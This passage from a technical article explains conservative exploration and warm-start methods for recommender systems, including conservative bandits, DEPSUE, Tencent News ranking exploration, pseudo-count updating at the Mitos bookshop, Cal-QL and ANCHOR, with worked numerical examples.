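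The slot rule used at Mitos does not limit the cost of exploration. If the three slots contributed equally to the 17% of profit that recommendations seemed to bring in, filling two of them with useless books would cost about 11% of profit. An owner with a 5% limit needs a rule that tracks losses.

### Saving up for exploration

Conservative exploration tracks a budget, which is the amount by which the system's total reward exceeds the minimum set by the site's owner. Wu and colleagues let the system explore only while some of this budget is left.

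Suppose the baseline earns €1 a round and the owner will accept a loss of 5%. After 1,000 baseline rounds the shop has earned €1,000 against a floor of €950, so its budget is €50. An exploratory round that earns nothing leaves the total unchanged and raises the floor by €0.95. The budget covers 52 such rounds, since 50 / 0.95 ≈ 52.6. A 53rd would raise the floor to €1,000.35, above what the shop has earned.

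| Average earnings of the explored item | Cost to the budget per round | Rounds that 1,000 baseline rounds pay for |
|---|---|---|
| €0.00 | €0.95 | 52 |
| €0.50 | €0.45 | 111 |
| €0.80 | €0.15 | 333 |
| €0.90 | €0.05 | 1,000 |
| €0.95 or more | None | No limit |

The shop doesn't know in advance which row applies to a new item, so Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, assumes the worst that the evidence allows. In each round it does the following:

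1. It calculates a range of plausible average rewards for every item.
2. It picks the item whose range has the highest top, as an ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule would.
3. It adds up what the shop would have earned if this item, and everything explored so far, had earned only the bottom of its range. If that total is above the floor, the system shows the item. Otherwise it uses the baseline.

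In symbols, the test before an exploratory choice in round t is

Σ λ(past choices) + λ(this choice) − (1 − α) · t · μ₀ ≥ 0

where λ is the bottom of an item's range and μ₀ is the baseline's average reward. An item that nobody has seen has λ = 0. With α = 0.05 the system therefore needs 19 baseline rounds before it can try its first new item, in round 20.

### The price of the floor

Researchers measure the cost of learning as regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. For n rounds and K alternatives to the baseline, Wu and colleagues prove that with high probability the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of the order

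√(n · K · L) + K · L / (α · μ₀)

where L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is the usual cost of learning without a floor. The second is the extra cost of respecting the floor. Halving α doubles it, but it barely grows as the site keeps running, while the first term doubles whenever the number of rounds quadruples.

A simpler plan would be to use the baseline until the budget could cover the worst losses of an ordinary learner, then switch to that learner. This plan's guarantee is much weaker, because the ordinary loss is multiplied by 1 / (α · μ₀), which is about 67 if the baseline sells a book with 30% of its suggestions and α is 5%. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid an extra loss of roughly K / (α · μ₀) in the worst case, even if the owner checks the floor only once, at the end.

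The extra loss from the limit is smaller when the baseline is nearly as good as the best option and most alternatives are clearly worse. The bound changes little if the baseline's average reward isn't known in advance. These results assume each item's average reward stays the same. When rewards can change in any way, Wu and colleagues' bound on the extra loss grows with 1/α², and they leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid that.

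The algorithm was tested only on simulated problems. In one, the baseline earned 0.5 on average, one alternative earned 0.6 and three earned 0.4. With a 10% allowance, the algorithm eventually did almost as well as an unrestricted one.

### Letting books share evidence

With 15,000 titles, showing each one once could require 285,000 baseline suggestions beforehand, which would take 54 days at Mitos. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) reduces this burden by describing each item in each situation with a list of features, such as genre and price, and assuming that the average reward is a weighted sum of those features. As with grouping, one response then informs the estimates for similar books.

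Their test calculates the system's total reward using the weights that make it lowest, among all those consistent with the data. If that total passes, the system may explore. Kazerouni and colleagues prove that the extra reward lost to caution then stops growing, because the system needs the baseline only a limited number of times. This loss still rises steeply with the number of features, and halving the allowance can quadruple it.

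In simulations with 100 items, four features and the tenth-best item as the baseline, the algorithm never broke the limit during the first 1,000 rounds. An unrestricted learner broke it often, especially when the allowance was small. The simulated rewards followed the weighted sum exactly, but the responses of a bookshop's customers won't. If the formula is wrong enough, the fitted weights can overestimate how well a bad book will do, and the guarantee then fails.

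### Why the tests hold back too much

In practice, both tests are more cautious than the owner's limit requires. Garcelon and colleagues, working on bandits, compared Conservative UCB with a hypothetical version that knew the true averages. That version did almost as well as an unrestricted learner, so the floor alone caused little of the loss. Most of it came from underestimating the reward from past exploration.

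Suppose a shop's usual suggestions sell 30% of the time, and it has shown 100 new books 500 times each. The new books also sell 30% of the time, for a total of 15,000 sales. With the simplest ranges in Wu and colleagues' paper and δ = 0.05, the bottom of each book's range is still zero, so none of the 15,000 sales count in the test. The shop then needs 950,000 baseline suggestions to justify showing new books 50,000 times, which would take six months at Mitos.

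Garcelon and colleagues instead count the rewards the system actually received and subtract a single margin for luck:

margin = σ · √( 2 · m · L′ ) + (2/3) · L′, with L′ = ln( 3m² / δ )

Here m is the number of exploratory rounds and σ measures the noise in each reward. With σ = 1, as in the first calculation, the margin is about 1,600 sales. The test then counts about 13,400 of the shop's 15,000 sales, and 58,000 baseline suggestions, or 11 days at Mitos, are enough. A single margin accounts for the way good and bad luck on different books partly cancel out. But if the books sold only 2% of the time, the 1,000 sales would be smaller than the margin and neither test would count any of them. A shop with rare sales would need ranges designed for rare events.

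Garcelon and colleagues' second change applies when the most promising item fails the test. Their algorithm then chooses the most promising item that passes, so the system may still learn something in that round, whereas the earlier algorithms fall back on the baseline.

They tried both changes on 70 simulated problems with ten options and a 5% allowance, and reported results for the one where their method helped least. On that problem, the new way of counting rewards reduced regret by 43%, the new choice rule by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%. With 30 options and 100 features, the choice rule accounted for most of the gain.

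With a 1% allowance, regret also fell by more than half in a test based on 19,181 people's ratings of 40 jokes. But the test simulated 100,000 suggestions to each person from those 40 jokes, so it is weak evidence of how much a real customer would tolerate.

Checking the floor less often also helps. If the next check is 1,000 rounds away and the allowance is 5%, the system can earn nothing in the first 50 rounds and make up for it in the other 950.

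### When a suggestion changes what comes next

All these tests treat each suggestion as a separate event. In a sequential problem, a choice can appear to stay within the limit and still leave the customer in a state where even the baseline does badly.

Suppose again that the baseline earns €1 a round, but a worthless suggestion also bores the customer, so the baseline earns only €0.50 in each of the next ten rounds. Each of those rounds reduces the budget by €0.45, because it adds €0.50 to the total and €0.95 to the floor. The suggestion therefore costs the budget €0.95 immediately and another €4.50 over the next ten rounds. The €50 saved from 1,000 ordinary rounds covers nine such suggestions, compared with 52 in the simple calculation.

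In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) define the floor by comparing the expected total reward of the policies the system has run with what the baseline would have earned from the beginning. They rejected a floor on the rewards actually received because bad luck could always break it. They also rejected a floor on each policy's long-run average reward because it would miss losses that occur soon after a change, like those in the example.

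Their algorithm, CUCRL2, runs one policy for a stretch of time before considering another. It uses the data so far to work out which models of the customers are still plausible, then finds the policy that does best under the most favourable of them. Before running that policy for T steps, it calculates the policy's effect on the budget under the least favourable model:

change in budget ≥ T · [ g⁻ − (1 − α) · g_b ] − span

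g⁻ is the lowest plausible average reward per step and g_b is the baseline's average. The span is the largest difference in total reward that the starting state could make. For the bored customers it would be €5 under the baseline, which takes 100 ordinary rounds to save. Because the algorithm can't know exactly how long the next stretch will last, it checks whether the budget would survive the longest one allowed.

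The guarantee requires more steps on the baseline than it does in a bandit problem. The number of baseline steps can grow with the square root of the total number of steps, so a site that runs 100 times as long may need ten times as many. Total regret still grows at the same rate as for the unrestricted version of the algorithm.

The theory is hard to apply to a shop because it assumes that customers can get from any state to any other under every policy, which is false as soon as someone leaves for good. The bounds also grow with the number of states times the number of actions, which is 1.34 billion at Mitos. The main experiment simulated a warehouse with room for six items, where the baseline earned 0.565 per step out of a possible 0.603. Over 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 stayed within every limit tested, while the unrestricted learner often fell below the floor early on.

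A shop can avoid much of the difficulty if each visit has a fixed length and starts afresh, because it can then treat a whole visit as one round. The number of cautious visits then grows only logarithmically. This approach doesn't account for effects that last from one visit to the next, such as boredom with the recommendations.

### Small random changes at Tencent News

A large site has tried a simpler rule on real users. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *An Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Customized for Multi-Task Fusion*, describe the short-video channel of Tencent News, which has hundreds of millions of users. The learned policy there doesn't pick videos. Other models predict how likely each user is to click on a video, finish it, share it and so on, and the policy chooses ten numbers that determine how much each prediction counts:

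final score = Πᵢ ( predictionᵢ + biasᵢ )^powerᵢ

Changing these numbers a little mostly reorders videos with similar scores. For example, video A might have a 40% chance of a click and a 20% chance of being watched to the end, while both chances are 30% for video B. If the power on clicks is 1 and the power on finishing is 0.65, A scores 0.141 and B scores 0.137. If the power on finishing rises to 0.75, A scores 0.120 and B scores 0.122.

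The system explores by adding a random amount between −0.15 and +0.15 to each of the ten numbers its current policy would choose, which are on a scale from −1 to 1. The engineers picked this range after noticing that newly trained policies rarely differed much from the old one. Training doesn't penalize the new policy for staying within the same range, because the data there are dense, but applies an increasing penalty outside it. A second penalty applies where 24 separately trained value estimates disagree.

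The system collected data for a day, retrained, and used the result as the next day's starting point, repeating this five times. Each round limits changes to a range, but that range shifts whenever the policy is updated. A number could therefore drift by up to 0.75 over five rounds even if every round stayed within its range, so an owner who wants to limit the total change has to measure it from the original policy.

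Liu and colleagues say that this exploration is about "210 times" as efficient as their previous method, which added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The paper later gives the figure as 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so "210" is almost certainly a misprint. The figure is a theoretical estimate rather than a measurement. If the old method spreads its trials over twice the width for each of ten numbers, it covers 2¹⁰ times the volume, and its trials are that much sparser. A direct calculation gives a somewhat smaller advantage, because about one in 420 of the old method's trials would have all ten numbers inside the new range. Both figures compare how densely the two methods sample a region the engineers already considered promising, and neither shows that the system learned hundreds of times faster.

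A one-week live A/B test gave more informative results. Users of the new system watched 4.64% more videos for at least ten seconds and spent 1.74% more time watching than users in the control group. The control used an evolution strategy, a simpler method that sets the ten numbers through repeated small mutations and considers only the immediate reward. The best of the other reinforcement learners, trained on data from the old noise method, gained 2.09% and 1.15% over the same control. The new system's lead over that learner is about 2.5% in videos and 0.6% in time, and it reflects the new training method as well as the new exploration.

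The five rounds seem to account for a small part of the gain. In an offline ranking test, the best competitor scored 0.7906, a version with a single round scored 0.7941, and the version with five scored 0.7953. Liu and colleagues also don't report how satisfied users were while the system was exploring on them, which an owner with a limit would want to know. Keeping the numbers close to the old ones makes a large loss less likely but doesn't rule it out.

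### Loosening the limit after each success

Small changes to a ranking formula do little for a new book that the models badly underrate. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) deals with items that the old policy could never have shown.

Their first method, Safe OPG, divides the log in two. It trains a policy on one half and uses the other to calculate a high-confidence lower bound of the kind Thomas and colleagues proposed. The training objective is

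estimated reward + λ · (similarity to logged choices that earned a reward)

If the lower bound is under the owner's floor, λ rises and the policy moves closer to what worked before; if the bound is above the floor, λ falls. The program repeats this check at each of 10,000 training steps, so the second half of the log influences the policy, although the bound assumes that it doesn't. The influence passes through a single number and is probably slight, but it weakens the guarantee.

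Safe OPG hardly ever shows new items. They don't appear in the log, so the lower bound counts them as earning nothing.

The second method, DEPSUE, launches several policies in turn and lets the later ones use what the earlier ones earned above the floor. If C is the floor for a single policy, the k-th policy has to satisfy

lower bound for policy k + average rewards of the k − 1 earlier policies, added together > k · C

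Suppose the floor is 95% of the old policy's reward and the first launch earns 105%. The second policy then needs a lower bound of only 2 × 95 − 105 = 85%. If its familiar books alone would give a bound of 100%, it can devote about 15% of its suggestions to new books, compared with 5% for the first policy. Customers' responses to those books enter the next log, so the next bound can include some reward from them. This works like the conservative bandit's budget, except that the system adds to the budget by beating the old policy and uses it one launch at a time.

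Kiyohara and colleagues tested DEPSUE only on simulated feedback. Their first test used 1,000 films from MovieLens, 200 of them new, with old policies that ranged from worse than random to nearly perfect. With one launch, none of the 210 runs fell below the floor, and in 30 of them new films made up at least 10% of the suggestions. With five launches, 103 runs reached that share, but five fell below the floor. The worst of these missed it narrowly, earning 93.6% of the old policy's reward.

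The items in the second test were 10,000 labels for Wikipedia articles, including 2,000 new ones. A suitable label earned a reward 80% of the time and an unsuitable one 20%. The comparison included a simple rule that follows the old policy 95% of the time and otherwise picks a new item at random.

| Old policy | Method | Reward relative to the old policy | Share of new items | Runs below the floor |
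|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | DEPSUE, one launch | 109.4% | 9.1% | 0 of 30 |
| Poor | DEPSUE, five launches | 103.2% | 10.8% | 0 of 30 |
| Poor | Fixed 5% of new items | 99.2% | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Medium | DEPSUE, one launch | 109.9% | 3.2% | 0 of 30 |
| Medium | DEPSUE, five launches | 101.0% | 6.7% | 0 of 30 |
| Medium | Fixed 5% of new items | 98.4% | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Nearly best possible | DEPSUE, one launch | 103.8% | 1.1% | 0 of 30 |
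| Nearly best possible | DEPSUE, five launches | 96.8% | 2.4% | 2 of 30 |
| Nearly best possible | Fixed 5% of new items | 97.8% | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |

Two ordinary offline learners broke the limit in every run, earning 56% to 84% of the old policy's reward, so some protection was necessary. When the old policy was poor or medium, DEPSUE with five launches earned more than the fixed rule and showed more new items. When the old policy was good, the fixed rule did better on all three measures. A site with a strong recommender might therefore prefer the simple 5% cap.

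### Whom each rule protects

The rules differ as much in what they leave untried as in what they promise.

| Rule | What it limits | Whom the limit protects | What it leaves untried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitos, as used | The slots open to exploration | Every customer, who always gets one suggestion chosen as the best | No title in principle, but most titles in rare states |
| Mitos with a cutoff | The estimated loss from each suggestion | Every customer, if the estimates are right | Good books with low first estimates |
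| Conservative bandits | The total loss at every step, with high probability | The owner | Items that look worse than the leader even on a generous estimate |
| Sequential version | The expected total loss, including effects on later states | The owner | Policies that look poor even under the most favourable plausible model |
| Tencent News | The change in the ranking formula in each round | Users indirectly, with no limit on their losses | Formulas far from the current one, and videos removed before the final ranking |
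| DEPSUE | The average loss over all launches so far, with high probability | The owner | Most new items, if the old policy is already good |

A floor on the total doesn't limit any one customer's loss, so a single customer in the first example could receive all 52 worthless suggestions. The owner could prevent this by keeping a separate budget for each customer. With a 5% allowance, every customer would get 19 ordinary suggestions before the first uncertain one. At Mitos, where customers got about six suggestions per visit on average, exploration would begin on the fourth visit. Newcomers would be spared the uncertain suggestions, but the shop would learn about new books only from its regular customers, whose tastes may differ from those of newcomers.

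## How much weight old logs keep once new feedback arrives

A warm start means beginning live learning from a model or policy that a shop has already trained on its logs. However the shop limits exploration, the main choice is how much each new response should change the existing estimates. If ten customers in a row ignore a book that the model rates highly, the shop could drop the book or decide that ten customers are too few to matter.

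### Imaginary showings at Mitos

Shani and colleagues made this choice with imaginary observations, which statisticians call pseudo-counts. They treated the initial model's estimates as if the shop had already suggested each book in each state many times and sold it at the predicted rate. The number of imaginary showings was ten times the number of times the state occurred in the log. With W imaginary showings, an initial estimate p₀, n real showings and k real sales, the new estimate is

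(W · p₀ + k) / (W + n)

The printed rule differs slightly because it divides by all sales of the book in that state. This would push the estimate towards 100% for any book that sells only when the shop suggests it. The version here divides by the number of times the shop suggested the book, which is the correct denominator for a sales rate.

After n real showings, a share W / (W + n) of any initial error remains on average, where W is the number of imaginary showings. Halving the error therefore takes W real showings, which is 10,000 in a state that occurred 1,000 times in the log but only 20 in a state that occurred twice. Shani and colleagues intended this difference because they had more confidence in the estimates for common states.

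The difference disappears in calendar time, because customers also reach a rare state less often. The figures in the table hold if the log covers one year, traffic stays steady and the shop suggests the book on every visit to the state.

| Book and state | Imaginary showings | Visits to the state per year | Time to halve an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established title, common state | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 years |
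| Established title, rare state | 20 | 2 | 10 years |
| New title, common state | 10 | 1,000 | 4 days |
| New title, rare state | 10 | 2 | 5 years |

The system corrects overrated books slowly, but it hardly corrects underrated ones at all, because the shop seldom suggests a book with a low estimate. Halving the error for such a book would take even longer than ten years. If Mitos spread its second and third suggestions evenly over 15,000 titles, the book would appear once in 7,500 visits, and halving its error would take 75,000 years.

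A new title's first estimate is 0.9 times that of the most likely next purchase, and it counts as only ten showings. If the most likely book has a 5% chance, a new title starts at 4.5%. If its true rate is 1%, an update after ten showings lowers the estimate to 2.75% on average. But updates can be up to three weeks apart, so the shop could suggest a poor new title almost 60 times in the common state before the estimate changed.

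The live test at Mitos took place after almost a year of updates. If the log covered a year, the initial estimates for established titles still had at least ten-elevenths of the weight by then. The test result may therefore reflect the initial model more than readers would expect from its date.

### Too much weight and too little

The initial model includes an assumption about how much a suggestion raises sales, and a heavy weight lets that assumption keep influencing the estimate even when it is wrong. Suppose a book sells 5% of the time without a suggestion, and the assumed rate with one is 5.5%. The table shows the estimate's typical error, in percentage points, for three weights.

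| Imaginary showings | True rate 5.5%, after 200 real showings | True rate 8%, after 200 real showings | True rate 8%, after 2,000 real showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

With 10,000 imaginary showings, the estimate is almost perfect if the assumption was right, but still far off after 2,000 real showings if it was wrong. With only ten, bad luck can spoil an accurate starting estimate. A book that sells in 5.5% of showings has about a one-in-three chance of selling nothing in its first 20. Its estimate would then fall to 1.8%, and the shop might stop suggesting it.

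If the initial estimate is off by an amount d and the true rate is p, the weight that gives the smallest typical error is p(1 − p) / d². This is about 118 imaginary showings in the example with a true rate of 8%. If the true rate were 6%, the model would be off by only half a point and the best weight would be about 2,300. The best weight therefore depends on how wrong the estimate is likely to be, which the Mitos rule doesn't measure. Purchase records contain no evidence about the effect of a suggestion, so a longer log would only have made the system slower to correct its initial assumption.

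### Letting live feedback set the weight

Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits*, show that giving old data a fixed weight can fail badly. In their example, the better of two options is ahead by Δ/2 in live use but behind by Δ/2 in the old data. With on the order of 1/Δ³ old examples, an upper-confidence-bound rule that counts old and new data equally leaves the better option untried for a number of rounds on the order of e^(1/Δ). For Δ = 0.05, that is about 485 million. The delay is so long because the rule's bonus for uncertainty shrinks with every old example but grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A learner that ignored the old data would do far better here, but it would lose a useful head start if the old data were right.

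Their method, ARRoW-CB, tries several weights at once. For each weight λ in a short list, it trains the policy π that minimises

λ · (estimated cost of π on live feedback) + (1 − λ) · (cost of π on the old data)

The method of Zhang and colleagues combines old data with live feedback using a weight λ, which ranges from 0 (only old data) to 1 (only live feedback). Before each new choice, it selects the λ that would have produced the best choices so far on live feedback. It explores by epsilon-greedy. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method never does much worse than ignoring the old data, with a penalty that grows only with the logarithm of the number of λ values it considers.

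"Warm-starting Contextual Bandits" tests ARRoW-CB, a method that adjusts how much weight old data gets as new feedback arrives, on 524 classification datasets with simulated feedback and varying amounts of corruption in the old labels. When the old labels were correct, following them without exploring worked best. When they were all wrong, learning from live feedback alone worked best, with ARRoW-CB slightly behind. When a quarter were wrong, ARRoW-CB beat every other method. It was the only method that was best or close to best throughout, which matters to a site owner who can't tell in advance how misleading the log is.

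Two differences make the result less useful to a bookshop. Each old example showed how good or bad every possible choice was, as if an editor had marked the right article for each reader, whereas a recommendation log shows the response to only one suggestion. The guarantee also weakens as the number of items grows. With 15,000 titles and 1.25% exploration, its allowance for choosing the wrong weight stays above 0.1 per suggestion until Mitos has made 120 million suggestions, which would take about 62 years. The shop would have to group its books first. It might also want separate weights for different kinds of basket, since the log could be reliable for detective novels but misleading for cookbooks.

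### Using old records in place of live trials

Banerjee, Sinclair and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Replay*, keep the old records in reserve until the learner asks for them:

1. The learner proposes an item.
2. If the log holds an unused record of that item, the learner receives the recorded result, updates itself and proposes again.
3. If no such record is left, the shop shows the item to a real customer.

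A learner that reads old records only as needed provably makes the same live choices as one that loads the whole log at the start, provided that extra data about other items would never change its choice. An upper-confidence-bound rule meets this condition if its bounds can only fall, because more data then can't lift a rejected item above the chosen one. Thompson sampling doesn't meet the condition, but reading records as needed still saved computation there. In a simulation with ten options, the learner used 117 of 1,000 old records before its first live choice and 396 by the end of 1,000 live rounds.

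The analysis also gives a rough estimate of how much exploration a log can replace. Each old record of an inferior item replaces about one live trial of it, until the learner has enough evidence to reject the item. For an item whose reward is Δ below the best, that takes on the order of ln(T) / Δ² records, where T is the number of live rounds. With a million rounds, this is about 5,500 records for a gap of five percentage points and 138,000 for a gap of one point. A year of suggestions at Mitos, spread evenly over the catalogue, would give each title about 130 records. An item with no records still needs all its live trials, as does every item in a shop whose only data are purchases from before it had a recommender.

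Artificial Replay is no safer with a misleading log than trusting every record fully, because both lead to the same choices. Banerjee and colleagues leave open the problem of stale or contaminated records.

### Why a good policy can get worse when it starts learning

The old log influences a neural network through the network's starting values, any old records that engineers mix into the new training data, and penalties for unfamiliar choices. The network has no explicit counts that engineers could adjust to change the log's weight. Researchers have often seen a policy that starts well lose much of its performance soon after live training begins.

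*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) traces one form of this drop to pessimism. Conservative Q-learning lowers an offline learner's value estimates to guard against overestimates, but it can push them far below the true values. Suppose a biography is worth €0.50 per suggestion, but the trained network values it at €0.25. During live exploration the shop tries a cookbook worth €0.32. As responses come in, the cookbook's estimate rises towards €0.32, the learner starts recommending it instead of the biography, and sales fall. They recover only after live data correct the biography's estimate too.

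Cal-QL stops the penalty from pushing estimates below the value of a reference policy, usually the one that produced the log. It replaces the penalty in conservative Q-learning with

E[ max( Q(s, a), V_ref(s) ) ] − E_log[ Q(s, a) ]

The first average covers the choices the new policy would make, and V_ref(s) is what the reference policy earned from state s onwards. Once Q falls below V_ref, lowering it further no longer reduces the penalty. If the old recommender earned €0.42 per suggestion, the biography's estimate would stay at about €0.42 or above, and the cookbook could not overtake it. A book worth €0.45 could still overtake it, so this protects only against choices that earn less than the old policy.

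Nakamoto and colleagues compared the methods on 11 simulated robot tasks. In the table, the best possible score is 100, and regret runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Method | Average score before live training | Average score after | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |
| Implicit Q-learning, which learns only from recorded actions | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
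| Standard online learner without a log | None | 4 | 0.96 |

In a pen-turning task with a robot hand, conservative Q-learning's score fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. Calibration helped most when the log was narrow, meaning that the old policy's actions varied little. The two methods behaved similarly on varied data. A recommender that always shows the same items produces a narrow log, so a shop might benefit from calibration.

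### Later remedies

Calibration is less reliable when the old records are no longer available during live training. Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, found that removing those records often caused a sharp early drop, and that Cal-QL prevented it on some tasks only. Neither slowing the changes in the value estimates nor collecting some live data before the first update reliably helped. They instead tie the policy to its offline version for a limited time, by maximising

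E[ Q(s, a) ] − β · KL( π, π_off )

KL measures how far the live policy π has moved from the offline policy π_off, and β falls steadily to zero. At a fixed β, the best policy shows each item with probability proportional to π_off(a | s) · exp( Q(s, a) / β ). Suppose the offline policy shows the biography 90% of the time and the cookbook 10%, and the mistaken estimates are again €0.25 for the biography and €0.32 for the cookbook. With β = 0.1, the shop still shows the biography 82% of the time, so live data can correct the biography's estimate. With β = 0.01, the shop shows the biography less than 1% of the time.

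After 400,000 live steps on six robot tasks, ANCHOR succeeded 95.7% of the time on average, compared with 84.2% for the next best method, 69.2% for Cal-QL and 61.7% for conservative Q-learning. However, Cho and colleagues picked the best of 18 combinations of settings for each task, and a shop can't try 18 versions on its customers to find out which one avoids a drop. ANCHOR also helped little when the offline policy was poor.

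*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) identifies another cause, in learners that keep imitating recorded behaviour. Once the old records are gone, such a learner imitates its own recent choices. Because those are less varied, it explores less, and the next round of data is narrower still. Freezing the model of the old behaviour stops this cycle.

A bigger log may not prevent the drop. In experiments for *SMAC* (2026), live training quickly undid what the learner knew, even when the log was large enough to learn the best policy from. The drop can also be temporary. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) followed one simulated robot through a million live steps, and the robot's performance fell sharply, recovered and ended above its starting level. Mitos would need about six months to make a million suggestions, which is a long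 time to wait for a recovery. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that no single method is best everywhere, so there is no standard remedy.

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated robots, and very little from recommenders. The simulation in *RecoMind*, which showed the value of a trained starting network, also suggests that progress after launch may be slow. The learner improved steadily when its reward was the simulated user's underlying probability of a positive response, but it showed no gain after 500,000 samples when its reward was only a yes or no, which is all a real shop would receive.

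A shop can probably avoid part of the problem. It owns its log, so it can keep old records in the training data. It can also retrain away from the live site, as Mitos did, and launch each new version in stages, so that a drop would affect only a few customers.

### When the log is out of date

Old records help only while they still match the shop. The catalogue is the first and most visible thing to change. At Mitos, Shani and colleagues deleted discontinued books from the model at each update, because the system might otherwise have kept suggesting them while their probabilities slowly fell. They also built a version that reduces the weight of every record exponentially with age, but never evaluated it.

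Decay would have let new feedback correct the initial model much faster. Suppose each record, real or imaginary, loses half its weight every 90 days. If the shop suggests the book on every visit, an initial error would then halve in about 14 months instead of ten years. But the shop would never have more than about 130 days' worth of evidence. A state that customers reach twice a year would have less than one visit's worth, so its estimate would depend almost entirely on similar states.

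The same decay also works poorly for seasonal shopping. Last December's records keep only 6% of their weight by the next December, although they are probably the best guide to what people buy as presents. The shop could give more weight to records from the same time of year, but then one unusual December would have a lot of influence.

Customers can also change, which affects how cautious the starting policy should be. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained several policies on the same robot data, from very cautious to very optimistic. The most cautious policy did best when the live task matched the data, but the most optimistic did best when the researchers changed how the robot moved and what earned a reward. The paper's method therefore keeps several policies and uses a contextual bandit to choose among them during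 live use. If the same pattern holds in shops, a policy that avoids everything unfamiliar is a good choice soon after the log ends but becomes a worse one as customers' tastes change.

Most warm-start methods have not been tested under such changes. ARRoW-CB allows the old data to differ from live feedback, but it assumes that customers stay the same after launch. Nakamoto and colleagues didn't study live tasks that differ from the recorded ones, and Cho and colleagues didn't test changing conditions. Alves and colleagues simulated a warm start in which nothing drifts over time.

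If the shop stopped suggesting a book a year ago, decay doesn't change the book's estimate, because the recorded sales and showings shrink together. But decay does reduce the amount of evidence behind the estimate, so an exploration rule with a bonus for uncertainty will eventually suggest the book again. The shop can then find out whether its customers have changed their minds.
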